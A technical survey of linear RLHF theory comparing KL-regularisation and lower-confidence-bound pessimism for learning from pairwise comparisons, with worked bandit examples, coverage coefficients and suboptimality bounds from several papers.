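# KL penalties and lower confidence bounds in linear RLHF theory

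## Learning a linear reward from comparisons, and two ways to stay cautious

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. Labellers compare pairs of responses, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical reward, and an optimisation step changes the language model so that its responses earn more reward. The reward is an estimate that is accurate where comparisons are plentiful but can be badly wrong elsewhere, so optimising it too strongly may produce responses that score well but are worse.

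Theorists have studied two ways to stay cautious when using a learned reward. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty penalizes the new model for moving away from the model it started as. A lower confidence bound (LCB) reduces each response's estimated reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Most methods that learn from a fixed dataset already use the KL penalty, while confidence bounds are hard to compute for a large neural network, so it matters in practice whether the penalty makes the bound unnecessary.

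### Prompts, responses and a linear reward

The usual mathematical setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The learner receives a prompt s drawn from a fixed distribution and picks a response (or action) a, which earns a reward r(s,a). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each response to each prompt, so the language model is a policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, chose this setting because the labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method much subsequent RLHF work followed, ranked responses based only on the current prompt.

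They also assume a linear reward, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a list of d known numbers, the features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. In a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. InstructGPT's training changed the features as well as the weights, so a fixed φ is a simplification.

A labeller sees two responses, a¹ and a², and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties the choice to the rewards:

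P(labeller prefers a¹) = exp(r(s,a¹)) / (exp(r(s,a¹)) + exp(r(s,a²))) = σ(r(s,a¹) − r(s,a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance. Much of the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst response still beats the best in at least 27% of comparisons. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so comparisons can't identify a constant added to every reward.

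Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights θ̂ that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(θ·(φ(winner) − φ(loser))) over the dataset. This is logistic regression on feature differences. The dataset is fixed, so the learner cannot request more comparisons of a response that looks promising. Some of the theorems instead assume that the learner observes a noisy reward for each response and fits θ by least squares. The two kinds of feedback lead to penalties of the same form, but not always to equally good coverage.

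### Why optimisation seeks out errors

Suppose one response has a true reward of 0.6 and so many ratings that the learner knows this exactly. Ten other responses each have a true reward of 0.4 but only a few ratings, so their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the learner picks the highest of the eleven, and the highest of the ten uncertain estimates averages 0.71. With probability 82%, at least one of them exceeds 0.6, and the learner loses 0.2 of true reward by picking a worse response because of estimation error. If the learner first subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate, an uncertain response can win only if its original estimate exceeds 1.0. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is about 1.3%.

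The same thing happens on a larger scale in RLHF. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern. Early optimisation raises the true reward because the policy still produces responses like those the labellers judged. Later optimisation moves the policy to responses outside the data, where the estimated reward keeps rising but the true reward does not. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting and treats it as a counterfactual problem, since the learner cannot directly evaluate responses that are missing from a fixed dataset.

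### The KL penalty and its solution

The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E[r(s,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). The reference policy π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model before RLHF. The inverse temperature η sets the strength of the penalty, and a large η means a weak penalty. Notation varies: Huang and colleagues write the coefficient in front of the KL term as β, so β = 1/η, and Xiong and colleagues write that same coefficient as η, which makes their η the inverse of the one used here.

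The best policy for this objective has a closed form. Fix a prompt and let Z be the sum over responses of π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)). Define

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = (1/η)·(log Z + log(π*(a)/π_ref(a))). Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, so the unique maximiser is π*, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Replacing r with the estimate θ̂·φ(s,a) gives the plug-in policy.

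Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this formula limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(η·r(a)) and Z both lie between 1 and exp(η), so π*(a)/π_ref(a) lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). The optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and raises that probability by at most a factor of exp(η). Without the penalty, the best policy is typically deterministic, and no such limit holds.

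How much this helps depends on η. In the example with eleven responses, suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.9 to the well-known response and 0.01 to each of the others, one of which is overestimated at 0.71. At η = 10, the plug-in policy produces the overestimated response about one thirtieth as often as the well-known one. The two are equally likely near η = 41, and at η = 100 the overestimated response is about 665 times as likely. This calculation does not depend on how many ratings the estimate of 0.71 is based on.

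### The lower confidence bound

A confidence bound starts from exactly that number. Let Σ be the average, over the n comparisons, of the matrix zzᵀ, where z = φ(s,a¹) − φ(s,a²) is the feature difference in one comparison. The feature norm under the inverse covariance, ‖z‖ = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), is small for directions in which the compared responses often differ and large for directions in which they seldom do. (When Σ has no inverse, a small multiple of the identity matrix makes it invertible.) Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error θ̂ − θ* has size at most

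w_n = C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

when Σ itself defines the size. In this bound C is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), with L a limit on the length of φ and B a limit on the length of θ. Large reward gaps make γ small and the bound loose, because a labeller who nearly always prefers the same response reveals little about the size of the gap.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated reward of any feature vector is then at most w_n times its feature norm. Subtracting that amount gives the lower confidence bound:

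LCB(s,a) = θ̂·(φ(s,a) − v) − w_n·‖φ(s,a) − v‖.

The vector v is a baseline. Comparisons only provide information about differences between responses, so what matters is the uncertainty about a response relative to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison involves the difference (0,1), so the data contain no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the uncertainty of (1,1) is therefore unbounded, even though the first weight never affects which response is better. With v = (1,0), it is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

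Xiong and colleagues split a learned policy's shortfall against a comparison policy into parts. One part is the error of the estimated reward on the comparison policy's responses, which is small when the data cover that policy well. Another is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true reward on the learned policy's own responses. This part is difficult to control because the same dataset determines both the errors in the estimate and the learned policy, which favors responses whose reward is overestimated. If the subtraction brings the estimate below the true reward, this part becomes zero or negative.

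One of their algorithms uses both protections in a single objective:

maximise E[θ̂·φ(s,a)] − w_n·‖E[φ(s,a)] − v‖ − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL term penalizes each response by (1/η)·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). This penalty depends on a density ratio and does not change as the learner collects more data. The confidence term depends on the feature covariance and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

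*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains a small bandit that allows a numerical comparison. Its rewards are halved here to fit the range from 0 to 1. The bandit has one prompt and three actions, with features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and true weights θ* = (0.5, 0.5), so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the reference policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and η = 9.19, the exponential reweighting gives π* = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

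Raising the third action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 incurs a KL penalty of log(50)/9.19 = 0.43 per use, at every sample size. The confidence penalty without shared features in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) subtracts √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N) from the estimated reward of an action with N observations, where S is the number of prompts and A the number of actions. At δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the third action has about 100 observations and a deduction of 0.44, which happens to be close to the KL penalty. At n = 1,000,000, the deduction falls to 0.044, about a tenth of the KL penalty.

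### Two measures of success

A policy's regularised suboptimality is how far its J falls below the highest attainable value. By the derivation above, this equals KL(π‖π*)/η, averaged over prompts. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves the same identity for multi-step problems, writing the temperature as β. Pure-reward suboptimality is the shortfall in expected true reward, without the KL term. Zhu and colleagues measure it against the best response to each prompt, while Huang and colleagues measure it against any comparator policy.

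In the three-action bandit the two measures rank policies differently:

| Policy | Regularised suboptimality | Pure-reward suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.069 | 0.495 |
| Regularised optimum π* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always the third action | 0.075 | 0 |

The policy with the highest true reward scores slightly lower than the reference policy when the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. A theorem about true reward therefore does not automatically apply to KL-penalized reward, or vice versa.

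### How well the data cover a policy

Every guarantee in this theory depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant policies. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the target policy, usually the optimal one. All-policy coverage requires the data to cover every candidate policy, which is a much stronger condition when the candidates are all the ways of answering a prompt.

The simplest coefficient is the density ratio C*, the largest value of π*(a|s) divided by the probability of the same action in the data. Zhao et al. and Ji et al. assume that the reference policy produced the data, so the denominator is π_ref(a|s) and, for rewards between 0 and 1, C* is at most exp(η). If another behaviour policy collected the data, its probabilities go in the denominator and that bound no longer applies. Liu points out that, unlike in ordinary bandits, π* gives positive probability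 to every action the reference policy can take, so C* is finite only if the data include all of them. Huang et al. use the average of the ratio under the target policy instead of its maximum.

Density ratios ignore the fact that similar actions share information. The coefficient D² takes it into account, for any class of candidate reward functions. For an action (s,a) it is the largest possible value of

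(g(s,a) − h(s,a))² / E[(g(s′,a′) − h(s′,a′))²],

where g and h range over the class and the expectation runs over the data. A small D² means that two reward functions which agree on the data must nearly agree on this action too. All-policy coverage bounds the maximum of D² over actions, and single-policy coverage bounds its average under π*. For linear rewards with direct reward observations, D² is the squared feature norm ‖φ(s,a)‖², with Σ now the average of φφᵀ over the data. If the rewards of different actions are unrelated, it is one over the action's frequency in the data.

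| Coefficient in the three-action bandit | Value |
|---|---|
| C*, the largest density ratio | 50 |
| Average density ratio under π* | 25.3 |
| Squared feature norm of the third action | 3.9 |
| Average D² under π*, linear rewards | 2.9 |
| Average D² under π*, unrelated rewards | 51.0 |

The third action is rare, so its density ratio is high. But its reward is the sum of the other two actions' rewards, and the data contain many observations of those actions, so the linear D² is low. Zhao and colleagues prove that C* can grow without limit in this family of examples while the average D² stays below 12. D² can also exceed C*, by a factor on the order of the feature dimension.

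This advantage disappears when the learner observes comparisons instead of rewards. Comparing the first two actions gives information only about θ₁ − θ₂. The third action's reward exceeds the first's by θ₂, and estimating θ₂ requires comparisons that include the rare third action. If the reference policy supplies both responses in each pair, the squared feature norm of the difference between the third action and the first is 51.0, the same as with no shared features.

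### The question and four answers

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty already provides the protection of a lower confidence bound. Zhu and colleagues hold that explicit pessimism is needed, because a policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward can fail at every sample size where pessimistic maximum likelihood succeeds. Wu and colleagues hold that the KL penalty is enough, because it keeps every candidate optimum within a factor exp(η) of the reference policy, so the plug-in policy reaches a fast rate without confidence bounds. Zhao and colleagues put the confidence bound inside the KL objective and obtain the fast rate under single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation and replace it with one based on the χ²-divergence, which penalises large density ratios much more heavily.

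## The view that an explicit lower confidence bound is needed

Zhu and colleagues argue for explicit pessimism mainly with two results about pure-reward suboptimality: a guarantee for the pessimistic policy and a bandit problem in which the plug-in policy fails.

### The confidence ellipsoid

The argument starts from the set of weights that remain plausible given the comparisons,

{θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ w_n²}.

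The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. It contains the true weights θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, by the error bound given earlier.

The radius w_n follows from the curvature and slope of the negative log-likelihood. A comparison with feature difference z adds σ′(θ·z)·zzᵀ to the curvature, where σ′(x) = 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)). If γ is the smallest value of σ′, the average curvature is at least γΣ. At the true weights, the slope of the average negative log-likelihood comes only from labelling noise, and with probability at least 1 − δ its size (measured with Σ⁻¹) is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Because θ̂ minimises the negative log-likelihood, γ times the squared error of θ̂ is at most a constant times the size of the slope times the error. Dividing by γ and the error shows that the error is at most w_n.

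Each reward lies between −LB and LB, so the gap between two rewards can reach 2LB. The lemma's statement has LB in the exponent of γ, but its proof uses 2LB, which is correct for a gap. 1/γ is about 5.1 when the largest possible gap is 1, about 150 when it is 5, and about 22,000 when it is 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ², so raising the largest gap from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 875.

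Theorists still build on this inequality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls it a standard tool and uses it to set up a worst-case reward objective. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies it to two reward functions at once.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm fits θ̂ and computes Σ and w_n. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over all weights in the ellipsoid, and returns the policy with the highest score.

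The minimum has a closed form. Let u(π) = E[φ(s,π(s))] − v be the policy's average feature vector relative to the baseline v. Any θ in the ellipsoid can be written as θ̂ + Σ^(−1/2)e, where e is a vector of ordinary length at most w_n. The policy's value under θ is then θ̂·u(π) + e·Σ^(−1/2)u(π). This is smallest when e points directly against Σ^(−1/2)u(π) and has full length, so the pessimistic value is

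Ĵ(π) = θ̂·u(π) − w_n·‖u(π)‖,

with ‖·‖ the feature norm under the inverse covariance. The learner therefore never has to search over reward functions.

This version averages the features over prompts before taking the norm, whereas the lower confidence bound introduced earlier penalises each response separately. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares the two. Averaging first gives a smaller penalty, because uncertainty in opposite directions on different prompts partly cancels. Penalising each response separately gives a looser guarantee, but that guarantee holds for any distribution of prompts.

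The baseline v shifts every estimated reward by the same amount, so it has no effect on the plug-in policy, but it does affect the pessimistic one. In the earlier example with features (1,1) and (1,0), Σ has no inverse, so suppose the learner adds 0.01 times the identity matrix to it. With v = 0, the penalties are 10.05·w_n for the first response and 10·w_n for the second. Because they are almost equal, the rule chooses nearly as the plug-in policy would. Because they are very large, a guarantee proportional to the norms in these penalties is of little use. With v = (1,0), the penalties are 0.995·w_n and 0, so the second response becomes the default and the rule picks the first only if its estimated advantage is greater than 0.995·w_n.

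### Why only the target policy needs coverage

Let J′(π) = θ*·u(π) be the true expected reward relative to the baseline, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy that the algorithm returns. The suboptimality of π̂ splits into three terms:

J′(π*) − J′(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The second term is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The third is the amount by which the learner overrates its own choice. When the ellipsoid contains θ*, the pessimistic value of every policy is at or below its true value, so this term is also at most zero. Only the first term is left. It compares θ* with the worst weights in the ellipsoid, and since both lie within w_n of θ̂, they lie within 2w_n of each other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

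J′(π*) − J′(π̂) ≤ 2·w_n·‖E[φ(s,π*(s))] − v‖.

The learned policy does not appear on the right-hand side. The proof is valid even though the learner chose π̂ using the same data that produced the errors in θ̂, because the confidence bounds hold for all policies at once whenever θ* lies in the ellipsoid. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*, so the algorithm competes with every policy that the data cover well.

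For the plug-in policy, the third term is the error of θ̂ on the policy the learner picked, which could be any policy. Li and colleagues give the standard bound for this case, with direct reward observations. It is proportional to √(d/n) divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, up to a logarithmic factor. A single badly covered direction makes this bound large, even if the best policy never uses that direction.

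### The four-action instance

A large upper bound does not prove that the plug-in policy does badly, but Zhu and colleagues show that it can with a bandit that has one prompt, four actions and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The features are (1,1,0) for a₁, (1,0,0) for a₂, (0,0,0) for a₃ and (0,1,0) for a₄, so the rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a₄ is best. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂ and provide information only about the second weight. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only source of information about the first weight.

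Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, the labeller prefers a₂ with probability 27%. If the labeller does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, which is bounded only by the limit on the length of θ (here B = 2). At large n the estimate of the first weight settles near 1.36, while the true value is −1. The table shows the result for n = 10,000 and an illustrative radius of w_n = 5/√n = 0.05, with v = 0.

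| Action | True reward | Estimated reward | Feature norm | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |

The plug-in policy picks a₁ and loses 1.0. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't help, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the first weight. The theorem guarantees an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the actual figure is higher. The plug-in policy picks a₁ or a₂, and loses at least 1, whenever the first estimated weight is positive. If the labeller prefers a₂ to a₃, that weight is positive with probability of about 98% or more at every n, so a direct calculation gives an expected loss above 0.26.

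Pessimistic maximum likelihood avoids both bad actions. The feature norm of a₁ grows as √n while w_n shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty on a₁ stays at about 5 at every sample size. The feature norm of a₄ is √(n/(n−1)), which is close to 1, so its penalty goes to zero. As long as the ellipsoid contains θ*, the lower confidence bounds of a₁ and a₂ are below zero and that of a₃ is exactly zero. The learner then loses at most 0.1, and nothing once n is large enough to show that a₄ is better than a₃.

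With a radius of 5/√n, that takes about 2,500 comparisons. The radius in the theorem is much larger. Features in this instance have length up to √2, so with B = 2 the proof's value of 1/γ is about 290. If the unspecified constant C is set to 1 and δ to 0.05, the guarantee is safe here, but the learner would stay with a₃ until n reached about 50 million.

### How much depends on the single comparison

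The instance is artificial in that it has only one comparison of a₂ with a₃ at every n, so that pair's share of the data falls as 1/n. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study the same linear setting but keep each pair's share fixed. Their algorithm estimates reward differences from weighted combinations of the observed win rates and picks the action with the highest estimate, without allowing for uncertainty. If the compared pairs determine all the reward differences, the algorithm's expected suboptimality eventually falls as exp(−n/(c·H)) for a constant c. The hardness H is a variance measure for the estimated gap divided by the square of the true gap, maximized over the suboptimal actions.

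Exponential decay is much faster than the 1/√n in the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood. Chen and Tan explain that adjusting δ in that guarantee can't produce the faster rate, because the right choice depends on the hardness H, which the learner doesn't know. Their result is consistent with the four-action instance, where the variance measure for the gap between a₁ and a₄ is n and the true gap is 1. For large n, H therefore equals n and the exponential bound never shrinks. Plug-in estimation fails there because the relevant evidence does not accumulate, whereas a learner whose dataset grew in fixed proportions would eventually recover.

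That recovery can take a very long time. Li and colleagues give an example with unrelated rewards and a fixed sampling distribution. The first action always gives a reward of 0.99 and makes up half of the data. Each of the others gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each is half as common as the one before it, except that the last two are equally common. At almost any sample size, some action has a good chance of appearing exactly once. Half the time its single reward is 1, so the plug-in rule prefers it or another overrated action to the first. With A actions, the plug-in rule's expected loss stays above a constant (about 0.02 in the proof) until the sample size n exceeds 2^A, or about a billion for 30 actions. The pessimistic rule's loss falls as √(log(An)/n) throughout.

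### The matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case. They consider all instances in which the feature norm of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most some number Λ ≥ 2. For d > 6 and n at least a constant times dΛ², there are features for which every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least

constant × Λ·√(d/n)

on some instance in this class. The upper bound for pessimistic maximum likelihood depends on Λ, d and n in the same way.

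The proof uses d/3 equally likely prompts with three actions each. Most comparisons are between the second and third actions, and a fraction 2/Λ² are between the first and third. On each prompt, the first action is either better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ. Each prompt has only about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons involving its first action. If Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), that is too few to determine which of the first two actions is better, so every algorithm chooses wrongly on a sizeable share of the prompts.

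The match does not cover γ. The construction uses small rewards, so it does not establish whether the exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable. It also does not rule out an algorithm without explicit pessimism reaching the same rate.

For direct reward observations, Li and colleagues improve on the ellipsoid by replacing it with a box, which limits the error in each coordinate separately after rescaling by Σ^(1/2). The box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors, and they construct an instance where the ellipsoid rule's loss is larger by a factor of about √d. However, rotating the features can change the box's guarantee by a factor of up to √d.

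### The objection from batch bandits

Reversing the first weight in the four-action instance gives θ* = (1, 0.1, −1.1) and makes a₁ the best action, with a reward of 1.1. The comparisons are unchanged and cover a₁ badly. Pessimistic maximum likelihood still picks a₄ at large n and loses 1.0. The plug-in policy picks a₁ whenever the labeller correctly prefers a₂ to a₃, which happens 73% of the time, so its expected loss is about 0.27.

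Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, turn this symmetry into a general objection. In their setting a learner has nᵢ noisy rewards for each of k actions, with no shared features, and must pick one action. They study rules that pick the action with the highest value of

(average observed reward of i) + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that prefers uncertain actions. For every α within the usual confidence width, the worst-case regret is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the count of the least-sampled action and δ is a small confidence parameter set from the counts. No algorithm can improve on a worst-case regret of 1/√n_min by more than a constant factor, so all three rules are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.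 The worst case depends on the least-sampled action, which may be the best one or may only look like it. If the gap is small, the data cannot distinguish these two cases.

They also show that no algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable performance on every instance; an algorithm that does better on one instance does worse on another.

One reply to this objection is that the worst case should not be taken over all instances. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) consider only instances in which the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C* of the data. They find that the greedy rule can lose a constant amount even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data, because a rare action may look better by luck. The lower-confidence-bound rule loses at most about √(C*/n), up to a logarithmic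 factor, and no algorithm improves on that rate for C* ≥ 2.

When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and picking the most common action has an exponentially small loss. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the confidence level makes the lower-confidence-bound rule optimal both for C* below 2 and for larger C*. With two or more prompts, however, the rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every C*.

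Xiao and colleagues themselves provide evidence for the reply. Their instance-by-instance upper bounds imply that the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many samples. The optimistic rule needs a good action such that all the worse ones have many samples, and the greedy rule needs both conditions to hold for the same good action. If a random half of ten actions has plentiful data, the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic one with probability at least 99.6%. In their simulations, the share of instances on which pessimism performs best approaches 100% as the number of actions grows, while with two actions pessimism and optimism each perform best on half of them. They also propose a criterion that divides a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Of the three rules, only the pessimistic one is close to optimal by that criterion.

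RLHF looks more like the cases that favour pessimism, because the number of possible responses is enormous and the models that supply the comparisons usually produce some good ones. But this is a judgement about typical data, and a dataset of mostly poor responses would weaken it.

A Bayesian version of the objection considers average performance over a prior instead of the worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a short proof that the greedy policy has the lowest average suboptimality. For each prompt, this policy picks the action with the highest expected reward given the data, so no other policy can have a higher expected reward under the same prior. However, the policy is greedy with respect to the posterior mean, not the maximum-likelihood estimate. A posterior mean based on one comparison stays close to the prior, which already guards against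 the error in the four-action instance. The result also depends on the prior being correct.

### No KL penalty in the failing policy

In the four-action instance, the failing policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest estimated reward, with no KL penalty or reference policy. The same is true of the greedy rules in the examples by Rashidinejad and colleagues and Li and colleagues. These results prove that maximising an estimated reward without any safeguard can fail, but not that a KL-regularised policy would fail in the same way. Whether it would in the four-action instance depends on how often the reference policy chooses a₁ and a₂, which the construction does not specify.

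For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest that practitioners can introduce pessimism through the policy training step instead of an explicit lower confidence bound. Their example is InstructGPT, whose training objective includes a term that keeps the policy close to the original model. They describe their analysis as a theoretical rationale for such terms, but they do not prove a performance bound for a policy trained with one.

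## The view that the KL penalty is enough

Zhu and colleagues see regularisation like InstructGPT's as a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, but they prove no guarantee for it. Later theorists prove that the plug-in policy needs no confidence bound if the goal is low regularised suboptimality, and that this suboptimality falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. They can prove this because regularised suboptimality is quadratic in the reward error, and a KL-regularised policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to make that error large.

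### The loss is quadratic in the reward error

Fix a prompt, and let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a. The regularised suboptimality of the plug-in policy π̂ is KL(π̂‖π*)/η. To see how it depends on Δ, move gradually from the true reward to the estimated one. For each t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the optimal policy for the reward r + tΔ, so that π_0 is π* and π_1 is π̂, and let Z_t be the sum that normalises π_t. Then

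KL(π̂‖π*) = η·E_π̂[Δ] − (log Z_1 − log Z_0).

As t increases, log Z_t grows at a rate of η times the average of Δ under π_t. That average in turn grows at a rate of η times the variance of Δ under π_t. Integrating twice gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ t·Var_t(Δ) dt,

where Var_t(Δ) is the variance of the error when responses come from π_t. The weights t integrate to 1/2, so for some intermediate policy the loss is exactly (η/2)·Var_t(Δ). A variance never exceeds the mean square, so the loss is also at most (η/2)·E_t[Δ²].

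*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of bound for contextual bandits. Its proof uses the mean value theorem instead of integrating, which gives η in place of η/2. The paper's lemma states the variance version as an equality but omits a factor between 0 and 1, which Wu and colleagues restore. The upper bound holds with or without that factor. Ji and colleagues trace the fast rate to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues on exploration with an entropy bonus.

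A small example shows why the square matters. Two responses have true rewards of 0.55 and 0.50, the learner's estimates swap these values, and the reference policy chooses each response half the time. Without a penalty, the learner picks the worse response and loses 0.05. With a penalty at η = 10, the optimal policy chooses the better response 62% of the time, the plug-in policy chooses it 38% of the time, and the regularised suboptimality is 0.012. Quadrupling the data halves the typical error, so the learner might now swap rewards of 0.525 and 0.50. The unpenalised loss then halves to 0.025, while the regularised loss falls by three quarters to 0.003.

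The difference comes from the shape of the two objectives. Expected reward is linear in the policy, so its maximum lies at a corner where one response has all the probability, and a small estimation error can move the learner to another corner. The KL term makes the objective curve smoothly around its maximum, so a small error moves the policy only a small distance and lowers the objective very little. The loss scales with the squared estimation error, so it falls as 1/n.

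Earlier analyses of the same objective, including the one by Xiong and colleagues, found only the slow rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues explain that those proofs bound the loss by the reward errors on π* and on π̂, and use the KL terms only to discard a negative quantity. This leaves an average absolute error, which shrinks as 1/√n.

### The reference policy limits the error

The data limit the reward error on responses like those in the dataset, whereas Var_t(Δ) averages over responses from π_t. The KL penalty connects the two. If the true and estimated rewards both lie between 0 and 1, so does r + tΔ. Every π_t therefore stays within a factor exp(η) of the reference policy, by the same argument as for π*, and

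E_t[Δ²] ≤ exp(η)·E_ref[Δ²],

where E_ref averages over responses from the reference policy.

This inequality limits the harm from responses that the learner overrates, as the confidence bound does in the proof for pessimistic maximum likelihood. Even a badly overrated response adds little to the loss if exp(η) is small compared with how rare the response is.

For linear rewards, the argument can use the same confidence ellipsoid as the pessimistic algorithm. A variance is the smallest mean square around any fixed point, so the factor exp(η) also applies to variances. Suppose the reference policy supplies both responses in every comparison. For large n, the variance of Δ under the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is then half of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*). When the ellipsoid contains θ*, this quadratic form is at most w_n², so

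J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/4)·exp(η)·w_n².

Since w_n² is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n), the plug-in policy has a fast rate. The ellipsoid appears only in the proof, and the algorithm never has to compute Σ or w_n.

### Data that cover every policy

The factor exp(η) is unnecessary under all-policy coverage, where the data cover all candidate policies. The squared error on any response is then at most D² times the average squared error on the data. With this, the mean-value bound gives a loss of at most (η/2)·D²·E_ref[Δ²], which falls as 1/n.

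In the three-action bandit from the first section, the largest D² is 3.9 with direct reward observations, while exp(η) is about 9,800 at η = 9.19. For comparison data, Zhao, Ye and colleagues measure each action's features relative to the reference policy's average. The third action's coefficient then becomes 99, which is the reciprocal of its frequency, minus one.

Their main algorithm reduces the effect of D² further by collecting data twice:

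1. It gathers m rated responses from the reference policy, fits the reward by least squares and computes the plug-in policy.
2. It gathers n more rated responses from that policy, refits the reward on all the data and returns the new plug-in policy.

For a constant reward scale and N candidate reward functions, a regularised suboptimality of order ε needs at most order η²D²·log N samples in the first stage (m) and order (η/ε)·log N in the second (n). For an infinite class, such as linear rewards, N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. The first stage brings the reward error below 1/η on every response, so any intermediate policy stays within a factor e⁴, about 55, of the policy that generated the second batch. This constant replaces exp(η). The coverage coefficient D affects only the first stage, so it adds to the total sample size instead of multiplying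 it. If the data are comparisons instead of ratings, both stages need exp(B) times as many samples, where B is the largest possible reward.

The algorithm uses no confidence bound, but its second stage requires fresh labels, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't get. A matching lower bound applies even to learners that choose their own data. For ε below 1/256 and η above 4, every algorithm needs, on some problems, at least a constant times the smaller of η·log N/ε and log N/ε² samples. The first quantity is smaller only when ε is below 1/η, so the KL penalty reduces the worst-case sample size only at high accuracy.

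The paper's simulations use five actions, ten-dimensional prompts and a reference policy that chooses every action equally often. At equal sample sizes, two-stage sampling has a much smaller suboptimality than sampling only from the reference policy. No action is rare in the reference data, so the simulations do not test what happens when a rare action's reward is overestimated.

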